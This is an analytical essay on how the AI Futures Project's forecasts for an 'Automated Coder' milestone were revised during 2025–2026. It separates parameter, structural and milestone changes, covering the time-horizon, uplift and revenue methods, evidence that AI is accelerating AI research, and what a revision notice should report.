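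Evidence also played a small part in 2025 because it was mixed. Time horizons at 80% success grew slowly, while the result at 50% was strong. In April 2026, when the new data was mostly consistent, the AI Futures Project moved both men's Automated Coder medians about a year and a half earlier without changing the model.

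## Where the three kinds of change run together

The April 2026 revision did not change the AI Futures Model's equations, but one of its new inputs is hard to classify. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year. The milestone's wording stayed the same, but in the model a less capable AI would now count as having reached it.

### A lower threshold for the same milestone

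The argument for calling this a parameter change is that the milestone's definition doesn't include a time horizon. The required horizon is only a guess about how capable an Automated Coder must be, so revising that guess doesn't change the milestone.

The argument against this is that nobody can check the definition directly. No company is likely to face a real choice between its engineers and its AI, and a reader of the April update asked how anyone would know when the milestone had arrived. If people end up using the time horizon to decide whether it has, the horizon is the milestone in practice. An AI with a one-year horizon would have fallen short of the milestone by December's standard and met it by April's.

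In the same update, the AI Futures Project also switched to a new version of METR's measurements. A three-year horizon on one set of tasks may not represent the same ability as a three-year horizon on another, so a forecaster might have to change the number to keep the requirement the same.

On balance this was a parameter change, because Kokotajlo still forecasts the event in the original wording. He lowered the number because Opus 4.6 impressed him, which is a reason to think that AI with a given horizon is more useful than he had assumed. It would have been a redefinition if he had instead decided that an Automated Coder only has to handle routine programming. The published change could still have been "three years to one", so only his stated reason distinguishes the two cases.

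### Structure stored as a number

In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential time-horizon trend with a purely exponential one, which delayed the projected arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. He didn't need a new equation, because the AI Futures Project had built the model so that users could choose exponential, superexponential or subexponential growth. The change still looks structural, because only the old curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

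In the simplified version of the model, each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. He set d to 1, which makes the curve exponential, and any value below 1 would make it superexponential. METR's own extrapolation of time horizons is a straight exponential with no d, so making the same switch there means changing the model's structure rather than a parameter.

Any structure can be stored this way. Take the toy model, with its constant growth rate g, and a rival in which AI research adds some extra growth h(E) that depends on how capable AI already is. One equation holds both:

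$$\frac{d\log_{10}E}{dt} = g + s\,h(E)$$

The combined equation is the toy model when s = 0 and the feedback model when s = 1. Someone who publishes it can later add research feedback by changing s, which is a parameter change under the strict definition. With enough switches, no revision would count as structural. In the AI 2027 model, the probabilities assigned to each shape of growth were a switch of this kind.

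The distinction between a changed number and a changed model depends on the starting model, but it is still useful once a forecaster names that model. It helps to look at the probabilities as well as the code. If the earlier forecast gave exponential growth a 30% chance, its median already included that possibility, and raising the chance to 100% only shifts weight between possibilities the forecaster had considered. If the earlier forecast gave it no chance, the revision adds a possibility that the old median left out, even if the code already had a switch for it.

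A structural difference between models can also have little effect on the forecast for a milestone a few years away. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before, and twelve doublings remain. The wait is 45 months at d = 0.99, 48 months at d = 1 and 51 months at d = 1.01. In theory these are three different kinds of growth, and only the first ever reaches an infinite horizon, after about 33 years.

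Kokotajlo's rerun had a much larger effect, a five-year delay, but his forecast might not move that far if he came to believe in exponential growth because, as he suspected, the required horizon might have to change along with the trend. If he had lowered the requirement from three years to one month, a value he considered possible, the forecast would have needed about 5.2 fewer doublings. At 5.5 months each, those doublings take 28 months, so nearly half of the five-year delay would disappear. Changing one parameter works like a structural change when it forces a forecaster to reconsider what the others mean.

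### New measuring sticks, similar dates

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was no longer sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It kept the horizon method but added two others, based on coding uplift and on revenue. Kokotajlo had already said in December that uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed, so the group didn't pick uplift after seeing which date it gave.

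Lifland and colleagues explained the uplift method with a model that has just three parameters. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the model tracks uplift minus one, and assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. If u₀ is today's uplift, u* the uplift at the milestone and τ the doubling time, the wait is

$$\tau \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from mid-August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

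The evidence for these values is loose. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo had a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. He also had an April survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4x, and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7x for research labour as a whole. In the Anthropic surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled every two months. But the 1.25x was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x was a geometric mean, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. After correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of the period, the group got a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

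The formula shows how much each of these choices matters:

| Kokotajlo's values, with one change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| No change | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 32x | September 2028 |

The full model implies 32x, but Kokotajlo used 20x because the full model doesn't account for AI doing some coding tasks even when it is less efficient at them than people. Choosing one figure over the other changes the forecast by less than four months. By comparison, the horizon requirements he had considered in December were more than ten doublings apart. The threshold problem remains with uplift, but it is much smaller.

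The full model uses the uplift estimates differently. It already calculated how much AI speeds up coding at each level of capability. That calculation depends on today's uplift, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the capability level at which AI can do all of them. The horizon method sets that capability level by extrapolating time horizons. The uplift method instead sets the current growth rate of uplift, and the rest of the model determines the capability level.

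For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project fitted a curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The group then guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year. Each forecaster combined the three methods using their own weights, with uplift weighted most heavily.

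The same update made several smaller changes:

| Change | Kind | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift method | New way to estimate an existing quantity | Small |
| Revenue method | New equation for the requirement | Small |
| Better software only helps once a company has trained a model with it | Structural | Slower progress after the Automated Coder |
| Model no longer treats today's pace as if AI contributed nothing to it | Correction | Later |
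| Lifland's research taste slope raised from 2.1 to 2.3 | Parameter | Faster progress after the Automated Coder |
| Forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown | Milestone | Earlier or none |

The old model applied each software improvement immediately, as if a company could upgrade an existing AI without retraining it. The revised model includes the wait for a new training run. This wait becomes a constraint when progress is very fast, so very fast takeoffs became less likely.

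With these changes, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from mid 2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's moved from mid 2030 to January 2030. The group described its timelines as slightly shorter. That description is fair if the shift is measured in years, but Kokotajlo's remaining wait fell by about a third. Individual changes may also have been larger than the net shift, since at least one of them pushed the date later and partly offset the others.

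The update's most important change, the uplift method, replaced the evidence behind one input to the equations that lead to the Automated Coder, but barely changed the equations themselves. This counts against calling the update mostly structural, even though it also added equations and a simulation of training runs.

#### Is the agreement evidence?

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods. It struck him that they agreed independently, since he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. He noted that comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario also gave a similar date. Events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the Automated Coder in mid 2027, or early 2028 if the true figure was 60%.

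The three methods are only partly independent. Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift inputs. More importantly, all three methods estimate the capability level needed for an Automated Coder, then use the same model to estimate when AI will reach it. If that model has the wrong growth rate, all three dates are wrong in the same direction. The trends also have a common cause, because AI that gets better at coding tends to complete longer tasks, help engineers more and earn more money.

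Suppose each method's date is typically off by two years. If the errors were unrelated, averaging three methods would cut the typical error to about 1.2 years. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would still be off by about 1.9 years. Two methods' dates would also typically differ by only 1.3 years, compared with 2.8 if the errors were unrelated. We should therefore expect methods that share most of their errors to agree closely, whether or not they are right.

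Still, the agreement helps answer one objection. Before August, a critic could say that the forecast rested on an arbitrary choice of time horizon, but a method with a much clearer threshold has now given a similar date. The agreement is weak evidence about everything the methods share, and problems with that shared part appeared within three months.

### A faster trend: new rate or feedback?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released measurements of pretraining loss for the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and it is lower when the model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, leaving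 out its latest internal model. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A forecaster could put this into a timeline model in three ways. Treating it as a one-time jump raises the starting point E₀ and leaves later growth alone. Treating it as a lasting change in the growth rate raises g. Treating it as the start of research feedback means replacing the constant g with a function, g(E). The first two change parameters, while the third changes the model's structure, at least if the model had no feedback before.

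The readings agree about the past and differ enormously about the future. Nobody knows what loss any milestone requires, so take a further fall of 0.3 purely as an illustration:

| Reading | What happens next | Years to fall by another 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | Back to 0.022 a year | 13.6 |
| New growth rate | Stays at 0.156 a year | 1.9 |
| Research feedback | Starts at 0.156 a year, and the pace doubles every year | 1.2 |

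The difference between a one-time jump and a new rate is much larger here than that between a new rate and feedback, and it should show up sooner. After six months, loss would be 0.067 lower under the new rate than after a jump. Feedback would lower it by only another 0.015, which would be hard to see with a handful of models.

#### The case for a one-time jump

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that the jump was the explanation to beat and that METR should have discussed it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up, and then used computing power that had been growing in the meantime. None of that would happen again next year.

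The older data give this some support. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. AI improved a great deal in those years, mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, which this measure leaves out. Similarly, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The factor of seven is so large partly because the old rate was so low, and it does not justify multiplying the growth of effective compute by seven.

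There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces during this period and used a small sample, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indices show no matching break, and METR has hypothesised that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

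#### The case for feedback

The best evidence for feedback comes from an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which had access to the company's internal data. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, discusses METR's report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. By Cotra's account, Anthropic's progress over the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the year before. METR judged that AI was probably the main reason progress was still that fast, but its reasons are redacted.

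Cotra estimated how much more research labour this would take. If better algorithms normally provide between half and two thirds of progress, they must advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra uses a slightly wider range of two to three for that speedup, which gives four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold.

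This argument makes the two readings harder to tell apart. With diminishing returns, AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at a constant faster rate. A steeper straight line could therefore result from feedback that only just offsets diminishing returns. If AI's contribution grew faster than that, the line would bend upward, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

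Others have proposed more ordinary explanations for the Anthropic data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI was not yet much help with research. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may have been late in scaling up the same kind of training. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that Anthropic's scores also fit a one-time jump when it introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the old slope.

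Epoch AI also found the earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks companies had been training for. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a similar reason for crediting reinforcement learning with the faster time-horizon trend: progress had also sped up on benchmarks where nobody expects superexponential growth.

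The main obstacle is that outsiders can't read the redacted evidence, which METR's investigators said includes most of what they found most informative. On the public data alone, a one-time jump explains a good part of OpenAI's loss curve, and late reasoning training is a plausible alternative explanation for Anthropic. But METR saw more evidence than its critics did and still attributed most of the current speedup to AI, which is a good reason to give feedback substantial weight.

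#### When the data surprise the model

The AI Futures Model already contains research feedback, so its builders had to ask whether its numbers or its equations were wrong. Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the model had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues estimated in November.

They kept the equations and the input ranges, ran the simulations, and discarded every run that failed to show the observed November speedup, rather than choosing new inputs by hand. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the filtered model's date moved later, because this implied slower growth than in a typical run that matched only the November speedup.

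Filtering is formally a parameter change because it keeps only the runs with certain combinations of inputs. But a surprise this large is also a reason to doubt the model's structure. Suppose someone gave the model's equations a 90% chance of being right and some alternative a 10% chance, and the observation had a 4% chance under the equations and a 40% chance under the alternative. After the observation, the alternative has a 53% chance of being right. The filtered date depends on the equations still being right, and the remaining runs may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. The group looked for mistakes in both its inputs and its modelling and reached no strong conclusion.

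### Tests for telling the changes apart

A good test of whether a change is structural is whether the old code could reproduce the new forecast with new inputs. It easily could for Kokotajlo's lower threshold, and also for his exponential run if the old code is the AI Futures Model. The simulated training runs are a structural change, because no input to the earlier version would make a company wait for retraining.

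The test should only allow inputs that the forecaster would defend, because a flexible model can produce almost any date if the user can enter anything. For example, someone could lower the required horizon in the April code until it produced November 2027, without believing the new horizon. The old code should also match more than one number, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles or the dates of later milestones.

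A milestone has stayed the same if a bet on its old wording would still pay out in the same circumstances. Kokotajlo's lowering of the required horizon in April did not change the Automated Coder milestone, because a bet on it would pay out exactly as before. A bet on a three-year time horizon, however, would no longer be a bet on his requirement. The August decision to assume no deliberate slowdown did change the milestone, because a bet on the new forecast would have to be called off if a government imposed a pause.

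Bets on the Automated Coder also need a referee, because the definition depends on what a company would prefer. The two sides should agree beforehand on what evidence the referee will use. Otherwise, they can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether it has been met.

### What a revision notice should report

A forecaster who announces a new median could make most of this detective work unnecessary by publishing a few more numbers:

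- **The milestone and its conditions**, with the new forecast's date for the old milestone if either has changed.
- **The old model's date with the new inputs**, and the new model's date with the old inputs wherever they still mean the same thing.
- **The reason for any new threshold**, including whether the measurement behind it has changed.
- **What the forecaster observed since last time**, separately from anything the forecaster merely reconsidered.
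- **The model's own median**, before any adjustment by judgement.

The most informative number to add in August would have been the date the April code produced when run with four more months of data and no other changes. Without it, readers can't tell whether Kokotajlo's median moved because AI progressed or because the group found new ways to measure that progress. The group's website lets visitors switch between the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods, which answers part of the question. Answering the rest requires keeping the old version of the model available to run.
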